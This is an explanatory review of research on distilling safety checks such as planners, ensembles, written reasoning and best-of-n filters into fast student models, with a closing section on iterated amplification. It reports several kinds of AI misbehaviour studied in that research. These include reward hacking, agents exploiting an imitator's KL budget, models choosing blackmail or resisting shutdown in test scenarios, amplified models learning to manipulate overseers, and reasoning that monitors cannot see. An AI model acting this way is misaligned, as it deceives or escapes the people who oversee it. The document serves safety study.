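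All the simulated winds were weaker than the 35% the teacher had planned for, so these tests show that caution transfers within the planner's set of disturbances, but not what happens beyond it. The researchers also tested errors in the drone's drag, which the planner's design had not explicitly included, but nearly every method succeeded, so the test was too easy to separate them. The method requires a known limit on disturbances, and the student must be retrained if that limit changes, although this took only 3.8 seconds for the simpler flight. Tagliabue and How list formal robustness certificates as future work. *Output Feedback Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation for Robust, Efficient Sensorimotor Policy Learning* (Tagliabue and How, 2022) applies the same idea to a student that sees through a camera, and tests it in simulation.

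### Model ensembles and the edge of the data

Engineers can't always state a limit on the disturbances. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, and the main danger is an action that looks good only because nobody has tried it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that a classic remedy is equivalent to a maximin rule, which assumes the worst environment in a set where every action missing from the data may earn the lowest possible reward from then on. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, such an action has a value of −100 under this rule.

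In a state that the data cover, this rule steers the agent towards actions that somebody has tried. If a state is missing from the data, every action there has a value of −100, so the rule doesn't favour any of them. A policy network trained on the rule's choices will still output an action in that state, and which one depends on how the network generalizes.

Another approach trains several models on the same data and treats disagreement between them as a sign of danger. Chen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, combined this with distillation. Their planner searches through the predictions of an ensemble and subtracts a penalty from each step's reward:

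penalized reward = r − λ · (standard deviation of the models' value estimates)

If four models estimate a value of 10 and a fifth estimates 0, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 4. With λ = 1, the planner subtracts 4 from the mean and uses a value of 4, whereas a maximin planner would use 0. The penalty is therefore less pessimistic than maximin. It also does not reflect errors that all the models share.

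Policy and value networks then train on the results of the search. The policy's input includes the history of the episode, so in principle it can learn to respond to evidence about which model is accurate. The searches start from recorded states and follow imagined paths for a limited number of steps, so the policy gets some practice near the edge of the data but not far beyond it. Chen and colleagues' method outperformed earlier methods on twelve simulated movement tasks and three tasks in controlling a fusion reactor. Higher average reward is weak evidence that a policy is cautious, since it could still act recklessly in a state unlike any in the data.

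Work from 2026 gives reasons to want this kind of caution and to doubt that training makes it last. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) compared ways of combining an ensemble's predictions when planning for a simulated four-legged robot whose run ends if it becomes unstable. Using the lowest prediction during planning updates worked much better than an optimistic rule, which favoured plans that only one model rated highly. This supports taking the lowest prediction while planning, but it doesn't show that a network can replace that step.

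*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied language models that first trained on fixed data and then continued to learn from a reward signal. It found that a more conservative first stage, which holds the model closer to a reference policy, could worsen reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward signal) in the second stage, although developers commonly assume it makes that stage safer. The teacher was not a planner, and the later training changed the policy, so the result bears only indirectly on distilled planners. It suggests that caution learned on one set of data can fail when the situations change. These results don't show what would happen in a direct test, which would distil an ensemble planner and compare its choices with the student's in states far from the data.

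### Asking for help when models disagree

A pessimistic planner with no acceptable option can also hand the decision to a person. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that may do this when its models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates, disagree. It keeps a large collection of these models and updates their probabilities as it watches the demonstrator. When choosing an action, it considers only models whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all the likelier ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to choose instead.

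Suppose one model gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, while another gives 0.3 and 0.7. The imitator goes left with probability 0.3, right with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.6. If both models gave the same probabilities, it would never ask for help.

Let w be the prior probability the imitator assigned to the correct model of the demonstrator, |A| the number of actions, and θ the probability of asking at each step. Cohen and colleagues proved three main results.

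- The correct model stays among the serious ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.
- The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12). Because this is finite, requests for help become rarer over time.
- As long as the correct model stays among the serious ones, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge.

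The third result doesn't require anyone to specify in advance which events are dangerous, and the environment never has to restart after a mistake. But the collection must contain an exactly correct model of the demonstrator, which is rarely realistic. The designer also has to set α well below w without knowing w. Finally, the result assumes that an action has the same effects whoever chose it.

The bounds are very loose. In a toy example, the imitator chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, using 531,441 possible models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If all models were equally likely at the start, the second bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although a run had only 32,768 steps. In practice the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, roughly 4% of the steps that needed a recommendation. No client left in any of 20 runs. The bound on unlikely events improves slowly, with the cube of a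 logarithm that grows by only about 14 when an event becomes a million times rarer.

Now suppose that developers train a fast student on the log of this system's actions, and that the first model in the two-model example is correct. The imitator goes left by itself with probability 0.3 and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.6. When asked, the demonstrator goes left nine times in ten. The log therefore shows "left" in 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 84% of cases and "right" in the other 16%. The student learns to act in these proportions without asking, because the log doesn't record which 60% of the decisions the demonstrator made.

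The developers could record "ask" as an additional action, but this only partly solves the problem. The teacher asks early on and then stops as its models converge, so the log can contain both "ask" and an ordinary action for the same situation. A student trained mostly on later data would see few requests. More importantly, the teacher asks when its models disagree about the current situation, and the student has no models to compare. If the models disagreed about a new situation, the teacher would probably ask, while the student would ask only if the situation resembled ones where the teacher had asked.

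Cohen and colleagues describe experiments with two simpler triggers. Menda and colleagues' system defers to the demonstrator when the imitators in an ensemble disagree too much. Zhang and Cho's system uses a trained function to predict the imitator's error and asks for help when the prediction exceeds a threshold. The ensemble still compares imitators at run time, but the trained function is an amortized check, so it can itself be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

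### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

Developers also use imitators to restrain other agents. They let an agent seek reward but limit how far its behaviour may move from that of a base policy that imitates people, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the distance. This is standard in training language models. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the limit can fail if the base policy only approximates the people it imitates.

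The problem appears even with a single action. Suppose people would never press a certain button, but the imitator is uncertain about this and assigns pressing it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always presses the button has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, from the imitator. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms.) A budget of 10 nats therefore allows the agent to press the button, even though its divergence from people would be infinite.

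The paper's main theorem extends this to an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with short programs. For each hypothesis about how people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts reward-seeking behaviour, so past data can't distinguish the two. If the second hypothesis's program is 100 bits longer, the imitator gives it at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the first. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to nearly optimal reward-seeking for the rest of its life, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 100 bits, or 69 nats. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and this works extremely slowly.

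Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open-weight language model from 2023. The agent played a teacher in a 256-token conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget to start the silence, because once both sides had been silent for a while, Mixtral also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent managed to establish the silence only part of the time. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the base policy's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons.

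A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base policy would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the imitator. The experiment supports the claim that agents can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator fails to rule out. It doesn't test whether nearly optimal reward-seeking is itself simple enough to need only a small budget, and Mixtral is far from an ideal Bayesian.

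They propose using the 2021 imitator as the base policy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any serious model, so if the correct model is among them, it never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Any agent within a given budget of this imitator is then also within that budget of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never press the button, the imitator gives that action zero probability, and no finite budget allows the agent to press it.

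Sometimes no action fits the budget, so the agent must be able to decline to act, and ideally a person then takes over. Nobody has found a practical way to compute this imitator for a large model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

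## Language models trained to answer without the deliberation

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers have several ways to make it do more computation before it gives a final answer. The model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, or draft an answer and then review it. In best-of-n selection, a program samples several answers and returns the one that a second model scores highest. Each of these procedures can act as a check because it may filter out a bad first idea. Because the procedures are slow, developers sometimes run one on many questions, keep only the questions and final answers, and train the model on those.

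Best-of-n selection with a safety classifier most closely resembles a planner. The sampled answers correspond to the possible actions, the score to Q, and the classifier to c. The classifier is a separate program, and an answer it rejects never reaches the user.

Written reasoning is a much weaker check, because the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, and nothing forces the two to agree. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model that, in a fictional dilemma, wrote in its reasoning that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and then went ahead with it. A model can also reason without checking what matters. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), sources with impossible statistics influenced three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B almost exactly as much as sources with valid ones, whether reasoning was on or off.

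### Four procedures and one failure

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to distil four slow procedures into direct answers. Psychologists call fast, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. The researchers used Llama-2-70B-chat (2023) as both teacher and student. They had no correct answers to train on, so they ran each procedure several times per question and kept the results that won a vote or stayed the same when the wording changed.

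In Rephrase and Respond, the model restates the question in more detail and then answers the restated version. System 2 Attention rewrites the question without biased or irrelevant material. Branch-Solve-Merge, used here to judge which of two answers is better, lists criteria, scores the answers on each and averages the scores. The fourth procedure is ordinary chain of thought on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

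| Procedure and task | Direct answer before training | Slow procedure | Direct answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Rephrase and Respond, tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| System 2 Attention, trivia with biased hints | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, agreement with human judges | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
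| Chain of thought, school mathematics | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The model learned the first three procedures and often outperformed its teacher. On the last-letter task, accuracy was 87.5% when the researchers skipped the vote. When they trained the model on its own direct answers, given without deliberation and filtered by the same vote, it still reached 69.5%, well above the slow procedure. Practice on the task and selection by vote therefore account for a good part of the gain.

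Training can build a check into a model's weights, as it did with Branch-Solve-Merge, a slow procedure for judging answers. A judge should give the same verdict when the two answers swap places, but the untrained model changed its verdict in 56.7% of cases. The slow procedure reduced this to 30.4%, using about 2,100 tokens of output. Training the model to answer without the procedure reduced it to 12.2%, using four tokens. The student was probably more consistent than its teacher because the researchers had discarded every training example in which the verdict depended on the order. The improvement also held on a second set of questions from a different source.

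Distillation failed completely on mathematics. Yu and colleagues' only explanation is that mathematics requires a very different kind of reasoning. Bad labels can't be the main cause, because although about 43% of the training answers were wrong, a student that had learned to reproduce them would still have scored around 57%. The number of steps is a more likely cause. A student can learn to ignore a biased hint in the same way on every question, but each mathematics problem has its own intermediate results, and the student had to compute all of them in its layers before writing the answer. This may also be why the Chessformer's accuracy fell on longer checkmates.

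### What newer models can do without writing

The mathematics result is partly specific to Llama 2. Jiang, Lu and colleagues, in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* (2025), found that models already trained to reason at length can absorb their own reasoning and then solve hard problems with very little text. Ordinary language models collapsed when they had to rely on their own reasoning in this way. Models released before 2024 also gained nothing from meaningless filler text between a question and its answer, but many recent ones solve substantially more mathematics problems with it, which suggests that they use the extra forward passes to compute.

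Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to test how much models such as GPT-5.5 can do without writing any reasoning. It rates each model by how long people typically need for tasks that the model gets right half the time under this condition. The researchers worry that developers can't monitor reasoning that leaves no text, and the same applies to a distilled check. A newer model might still carry out some of the check in its layers, as Leela's network partly looks ahead, but developers can't tell from a four-token verdict whether it did.

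### Safety with the reasoning switched off

Some models let the user turn written reasoning on or off without changing the weights. In most tests, turning it off has produced fewer harmful answers, which is the opposite of what should happen if the reasoning worked as a safety check.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to four sizes of Qwen3 and had another model judge the replies.

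| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The difference for the largest model could be due to chance. A model can also write harmful instructions in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. When the researchers counted unsafe content in either the reasoning or the answer, turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate by 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points, and the increase was clear for all four model sizes.

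Other studies also found that reasoning can do harm, but their results differ on how the effect depends on model size. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) used 2,000 harmful requests and found that every size of Qwen3 gave more harmful answers with reasoning turned on, with the widest gap in the largest model. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning increased risk in the smallest Qwen3 model and in the one with 235 billion parameters, but reduced it in the sizes in between. The studies used different requests and judges, which may fully explain the disagreement.

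One plausible reading is that these models learned to reason in order to complete tasks, and a harmful request is also a task. Latif and colleagues mention this tension but don't claim to have shown it is the cause. If it is, a developer who trains away ordinary problem-solving reasoning may lose accuracy without losing any safety.

The switch only partly suppresses reasoning, though. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens on competition mathematics problems with reasoning off, compared with 11,394 with it on, and it sometimes used phrases such as "wait". Its accuracy was 24% with reasoning off and 63% with it on. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likewise describes the short mode of released models as a softened form of thinking. The switch also differs from distillation, which would train the short mode on answers that the long mode had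 selected.

### Dropping the policy and keeping the reasoning

Reasoning may be a better check if the model is trained to reason about safety rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models this way.

1. Developers put the relevant part of the written safety policy into the prompt, next to a user's request. A reasoning model then writes its reasoning and an answer.
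2. A reward model that can also read the policy filters the results.
3. The developers delete the policy from the prompt and train the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer.
4. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores the model's new answers.

Earlier methods, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, used the written rules only to produce labels, and the model had to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's o-series model learns the text of the policy and writes out how it applies to each request. In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded request for a way to take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the request, writes that the policy forbids helping, and refuses.

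Deliberative alignment stores the safety policy in the model's weights, but the model still needs computation at run time to apply the policy to each case. If OpenAI changes the policy, the model will keep recalling the old one until the company retrains it or puts the new text in the prompt. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted more attacks than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. This is encouraging, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy training.

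*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trains smaller models on policy-guided reasoning and answers from stronger models. The larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses in the training data, so the choice of teacher affects what the student copies.

Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with a prompt telling it to assess each request and refuse harmful ones, and rewarded safe and helpful replies. When they tested it without the prompt, unsafe responses had fallen from 15.4% to 9.9%, and accuracy in mathematics had barely changed (93.0% before and 92.5% after). The model kept some of the behaviour without the prompt, much as some robots kept safe habits without a filter. The prompt alone doesn't explain the gain, because a version trained with the same prompt, but without a term holding the weights near their starting values, still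 gave 13.8% unsafe responses, which may be no improvement. Each result comes from a single training run.

### Whose outputs the student trains on

A student model can learn from text its teacher wrote, or it can write its own text while the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. The second method is called on-policy distillation. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) cites the DAgger paper.

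Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, compared the two methods on safety. Their teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into its first stage of training by rewriting dangerous web pages and adding refusals. The student was an ordinary model of the same size. The researchers measured how often harmful requests succeeded before and after training each model further on harmless school mathematics. Such training often reduces a model's safety.

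| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | After further training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Ordinary model with standard safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Student trained on the teacher's outputs | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Student trained on its own outputs | 0.16% | 5.16% |

A test before the mathematics training would have shown almost no difference between the two students, but the safety from on-policy distillation lasted. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the teacher being able to correct the student at the points where the student itself was about to write something harmful, which matches the explanation for DAgger. The choice of teacher also mattered. When the researchers used on-policy distillation with a teacher that had only standard safety training, the student's rate rose from 1.78% to 15.82%.

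However, the comparison changed two things at once. The on-policy student minimized the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence and the other student minimized the forward version. With p for the student's probabilities and q for the teacher's, these are

reverse: Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

forward: Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v))

where the sum runs over possible next tokens v. Suppose the next token is either harmful or harmless, and the student gives the harmful one a probability of 0.3 while the teacher gives it 0.001. The reverse divergence is about 1.46 and the forward one about 0.35. The reverse version penalizes a student heavily for writing what its teacher would not, so part of the benefit may come from the formula.

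*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) separated the effect of whose outputs the student trains on from the effect of which divergence it uses. The experiment tested a harmless habit, with a teacher instructed to write in Spanish. The student avoided picking up the Spanish only when it trained on its own outputs with the reverse divergence, so both factors matter, at least for style. The same combination made safety last in another experiment.

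Dispositions towards harm can pass to a student model even when nobody intends it. *Imprinting* (2026) used distillation to train students on ordinary tasks, with teachers that differed in how readily they accepted harm. The students became more like their teachers in this respect. The effect was consistent when the teacher was Qwen3-32B and weaker with a Mistral model. It also appeared in on-policy distillation, where the student never sees text written by the teacher.

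Transfer also weakened between model families. Shang and colleagues distilled the same teacher into Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. After the mathematics training, 11.6% of harmful requests succeeded against the smaller model and 11.9% against the larger, compared with 18.7% and 16.7% after standard safety training. When at least a fifth of the later training data was itself harmful, the original student lost its advantage over standard safety training, while the teacher remained much safer. SafeLM was the only safety-trained teacher of its kind in these tests, and it is not a planner. The student copied a disposition from it and has no run-time safety check.

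In other work, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information. *PolicyAlign* (2026) trains a model on its own outputs to match a copy that can read the written policy. *EOPSA* (2026) uses a similar arrangement but trains only on the tokens that matter for safety. Its student with 1.7 billion parameters improved by 137% of its teacher's gain, and its student with 4 billion improved by 103%. A student can therefore be safer than its teacher on a benchmark, perhaps because it drops the teacher's hesitations.

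The method can also fail badly. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a large gap between teacher and student can turn the teacher's corrections into noise. In one experiment in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student learned to produce degenerate text that the teacher happened to score highly. The teacher would not have written that text itself, but its probabilities were unreliable for text so unlike its own.

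### Distilling the selection of answers

In best-of-n selection, a student trains on the answers the selector picked. Suppose the selector chooses from eight samples and uses a perfect classifier to reject unsafe ones. If the model answers a request unsafely 20% of the time, all eight samples are unsafe about once in 390,000 attempts. If it answers unsafely 90% of the time, all eight are unsafe in 43% of attempts. The program can then decline to answer, but those attempts produce no training examples unless the developers add a refusal. The student therefore gets the fewest examples for the requests where the check matters most.

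The student also learns the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of unsafe answers and passes all safe ones, and the program samples until an answer passes. Then 1.2% of the accepted answers to the first request are unsafe, and 31% of those to the second. Running the same classifier on the student's answers later would catch many of its new errors but few of the inherited ones, because the student learned those from answers the classifier had already passed.

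A selector can also read the whole answer before deciding, which the student can't do because it has to choose its first words before the rest exists. This problem arises in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026), which combines several models using weights that depend on the finished text. Rejection sampling gives exact results, but takes computation in proportion to the number of models. The proposed student runs faster, but it sees only the text so far and approximates the result.

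Selection also limits how far behaviour can move. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a proof that the selected answers diverge from the original model's by at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 1.2 nats for eight samples. No answer can become more than eight times as likely as before. A student trained on the selected answers has no such guarantee, since training changes its weights and therefore its replies to requests that no classifier ever scored.

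*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n selection but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. Selection uses only the ranking, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are.

Direct comparisons are scarce. *FASTER* (2026) studied reinforcement-learning policies that generate several candidate actions and keep the one with the highest estimated value. Distilling that choice into a single policy worked substantially worse than a method that still filtered candidates at run time. The paper attributes this to the value estimates, which kept changing the distillation target during training. A fixed safety classifier would not cause that problem.

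Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic generated thousands of scenarios that tempt an AI system to sabotage a rival or prevent its own shutdown, then used a judge model to select about 10,000 transcripts in which the system resisted. Although all these transcripts showed the correct choice, training Claude Sonnet 4 on them reduced misbehaviour in similar test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training worked even less well, which the researchers attributed to that model's poor judgement in such situations.

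### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues then changed how the training answers were written. They added instructions to the prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and deleted these instructions before training. The model writing the answers still resisted the temptation, but it more often explained why. Training on the new answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The new answers still produced better results than the old ones when the training sets were the same size.

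Another kind of training used conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, rather than facing temptation itself. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of tempting scenarios. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader set of automated safety tests. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the tempting scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

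Anthropic's model spec midtraining teaches a model the content and purpose of its rules before showing it examples, because demonstrations are compatible with many principles and a student may learn the wrong one. A planner's labels are ambiguous in the same way, and attaching an explanation to a label restores some of the missing information.

The experiments don't separate the effect of including reasons from the effect of better answers in general. In the advice data, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, and without it misbehaviour was 19%. This rewriting may have improved the advice in several ways besides adding reasons. The tests also cover a limited set of fictional situations.

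The trained model also kept deliberating. The researchers had turned off the separate reasoning mode in the training data, so the reasons were part of the visible answers. In a published example from the blackmail test, the model trained on advice lists five options, rejects blackmail as a violation of its values and chooses to comply with its shutdown. The benefit may therefore depend on writing out the reasons each time. Kutasov and colleagues did not test the model with its answers restricted to the choice alone.

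## Iterated distillation and amplification, where safety depends on the copy

Most of the students described so far copied a teacher that stayed the same. Paul Christiano, who has led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed building general AI systems by copying a teacher that improves with its student, as in Go. In iterated distillation and amplification, the teacher is a person working with many copies of the latest student. This teacher can deliberate and reject bad answers. People end up using a fast copy of the teacher, so the proposal's safety depends on how well the copying works.

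### How a round works

Christiano, in *Iterated Amplification*, presents the scheme as a general outline into which developers can substitute different algorithms. It starts with a person, H.

1. H trains a model, A(0), to imitate the way H does a task.
2. H takes on harder tasks with the help of many copies of A(0). Together they form a slower and more careful system, Amplify(H, A(0)).
3. A new model, A(1), trains to give the same answers as this system in much less time.
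4. H replaces the copies of A(0) with copies of A(1), and the cycle repeats.

In general, A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(n))). To act as a personal assistant, H might have one copy of A(n) find a time for a weekly meeting, another order lunch and a third balance the client's budget. H would then combine the results.

The scheme is meant to avoid a trade-off between ability and safety. Rewarding a model for results may produce strategies better than any person's, but the reward only approximates what people want. Imitating people is safer but limits the model to human ability. Christiano hoped that amplification could keep raising ability while each training step stayed close to imitation.

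### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano compared his scheme with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero and learned in much the same way. The model corresponds to AlphaGo Zero's network, and H with many copies of it corresponds to the program's search.

Christiano thought that searching for ways to achieve a simple real-world goal would not keep a system aligned (trying to do what its users want), so he didn't propose using tree search itself outside games. Letting an aligned model "think longer" might make it both smarter and more aligned.

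The comparison doesn't extend to the final score. A simulated game of Go always ends with a winner, even if both sides play at random, so the search receives a signal that doesn't come from the network. H and the copies have no such signal when they discuss whether a plan is wise. A reply in the comments concedes that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" for this reason and more likely to be stable.

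Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar point in 2018 with an imaginary Go network whose moves improve somewhat if it runs longer. Developers could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 passes, run the second network for another 200, and so on. The extra rounds won't help if the original network's play stops improving, and developers have no outside score to tell whether the moves are getting better or worse. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers that way.

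A reliable score isn't sufficient either. KataGo's training games ended with correct scores, and its network still misjudged rings.

### The argument in four premises

The case for the safety of a single round can be laid out as four premises.

1. The amplified system gives an acceptable answer to every input.
2. The student's answers closely match the amplified system's answers in training.
3. Small mismatches don't turn an acceptable answer into an unacceptable one.
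4. The inputs in deployment resemble the inputs in training.

If all four hold, the student's answers in deployment are acceptable too, and developers can safely use copies of it in the next round.

A simple bound shows how much each premise contributes. Let a be the share of training inputs on which the amplified system's answer is unacceptable. Let m be the share on which its answer is acceptable and the student's is not. Let t be the total variation distance between training and deployment, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any group of inputs. Then

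share of unacceptable answers in deployment ≤ a + m + t

With a = 0, m = 0.5% and t = 2%, up to 2.5% of answers could be unacceptable. For a system that answers a million questions a day, that is up to 25,000 unacceptable answers. Many products work with error rates like that, but the argument is meant for systems where a single unacceptable answer could be a catastrophe.

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

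Yudkowsky's main objection to the first premise is that a system built from safe parts can be unsafe. People can follow written rules that together carry out a computation none of them understands, and their good intentions then don't affect what it does. He asked how helpers who each work for one day, and can learn algebra in that time, could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If they managed it only by running a program they didn't understand, the outcome would depend on the program's aims rather than theirs.

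Christiano replied that his argument doesn't rest on adding up safe parts. In his view, systems become misaligned because something in them optimizes for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak models that don't do this and combine them in ways that don't introduce it. He accepted that aligned helpers could still end up running a harmful optimization, and that the scheme would then fail. He thought the way to find out whether people can divide difficult thinking into small, understandable pieces was to run experiments on simple tasks.

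Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, objected that a system is aligned only for certain tasks and at a certain level of power. A spam filter, for example, is harmless as long as it can only sort messages. Each round gives the new model harder tasks and more options, so evidence that A(n) was safe on its own tasks doesn't show that A(n+1) will be safe on the new ones.

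Armstrong also described how the teacher could become corrupt. Suppose H asks several copies for a plan and stops them all as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then favours whatever wins H's approval fastest. After a few rounds, the models could be very good at manipulating H, who would have to rely on those same models to detect the manipulation.

The danger is greater if the amplified system grades the student's answers instead of demonstrating its own. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* (2023) points out that when one network trains on another's feedback, the training objective rewards it for exploiting the other's weaknesses. A student trained only to imitate gains nothing by finding answers that the amplified system would wrongly prefer.

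### How exact the copy has to be

Yudkowsky granted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person. He doubted that anyone could build one safely, because imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, beating the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku is easier than playing so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. A model that could imitate people this closely would have to be extremely capable, and developers would need to trust it before the scheme had produced anything trustworthy.

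Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said his approach doesn't depend on it. Safety then depends on which imperfections the copy has. Yudkowsky thought that a copy identical to Christiano but slightly less intelligent would probably be safe. A copy that merely looks human to a human judge offers no protection against anything the judge can't detect. For example, when asked for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, it might write one that also sends out radio signals.

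Christiano answered that the overseer should be smarter than the student and able to examine its internal computation, so that it can recognize a hidden side effect. He also said the student should aim to be corrigible, which means helping its users and keeping them in control. A commenter on Armstrong's post explained the hope that corrigibility is easier to learn than human values and tolerates larger errors. A model that was slightly clumsy at helping would still accept correction, which a model with slightly wrong values could have a reason to resist. The same commenter warned that this advantage might not exist, and Christiano called a related hope highly speculative.

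The hope that a distilled copy stays corrigible needs testing, since the student in *SD-DPC* hit the obstacle despite staying close to its teacher's actions. Hertneck and colleagues could check their reactor network's error against a margin the controller was designed to tolerate, but nobody has measured a comparable margin for corrigibility.

### Inputs that training did not cover

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) describes the failure that most directly threatens the fourth premise, in which a model performs well on its training distribution but behaves unacceptably on some input during deployment. Good average performance can't rule this out, so the post, following Christiano, adds a separate requirement that the model always behave acceptably.

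Christiano's scheme can keep training after deployment, with the amplified system labelling new inputs much as DAgger's teacher does. He acknowledged that a model may perform arbitrarily badly before the corrective data arrives, and that after a catastrophe it will usually be too late to collect any. A commenter added that human feedback could be very slow compared with how fast AI systems think. Christiano hoped to break hard questions into pieces so simple that a person's answers would cover them under any conditions, or to remove the person altogether. He gave this a better than even chance if the scheme works at all.

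In the comments on the 2017 post, one reader called making the distillation step safe the "hardest challenge" of the approach. Another pointed to Christiano's ideas for improving worst-case behaviour. The first reader doubted that models trained under such restrictions could compete with unrestricted ones. They gave OpenAI a 10% chance of building an aligned system this way within five times the time needed for an unrestricted one, and a 60% chance within 100 times.

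Christiano was more hopeful. In 2017 he estimated a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train harmless, state-of-the-art agents. But in 2018 he named worst-case performance as one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with current methods might be impossible.

### How failures add up

Suppose each distillation causes unacceptable answers on 0.5% of inputs, and these failures persist in later rounds. After twenty rounds, the student fails on 10% of inputs if each round affects different inputs, or about 9.5% (1 − 0.995²⁰) if each round affects inputs at random. If every round affects the same inputs, the total stays at 0.5%.

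This calculation leaves out amplification, which can remove failures or spread them. Let f(n) be the failure rate after round n, and let g be the number of failures that each existing failure leads to in the next round. Then

f(n+1) = g · f(n) + 0.5%

| g | Failure rate after 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 4.4% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 28.6% |

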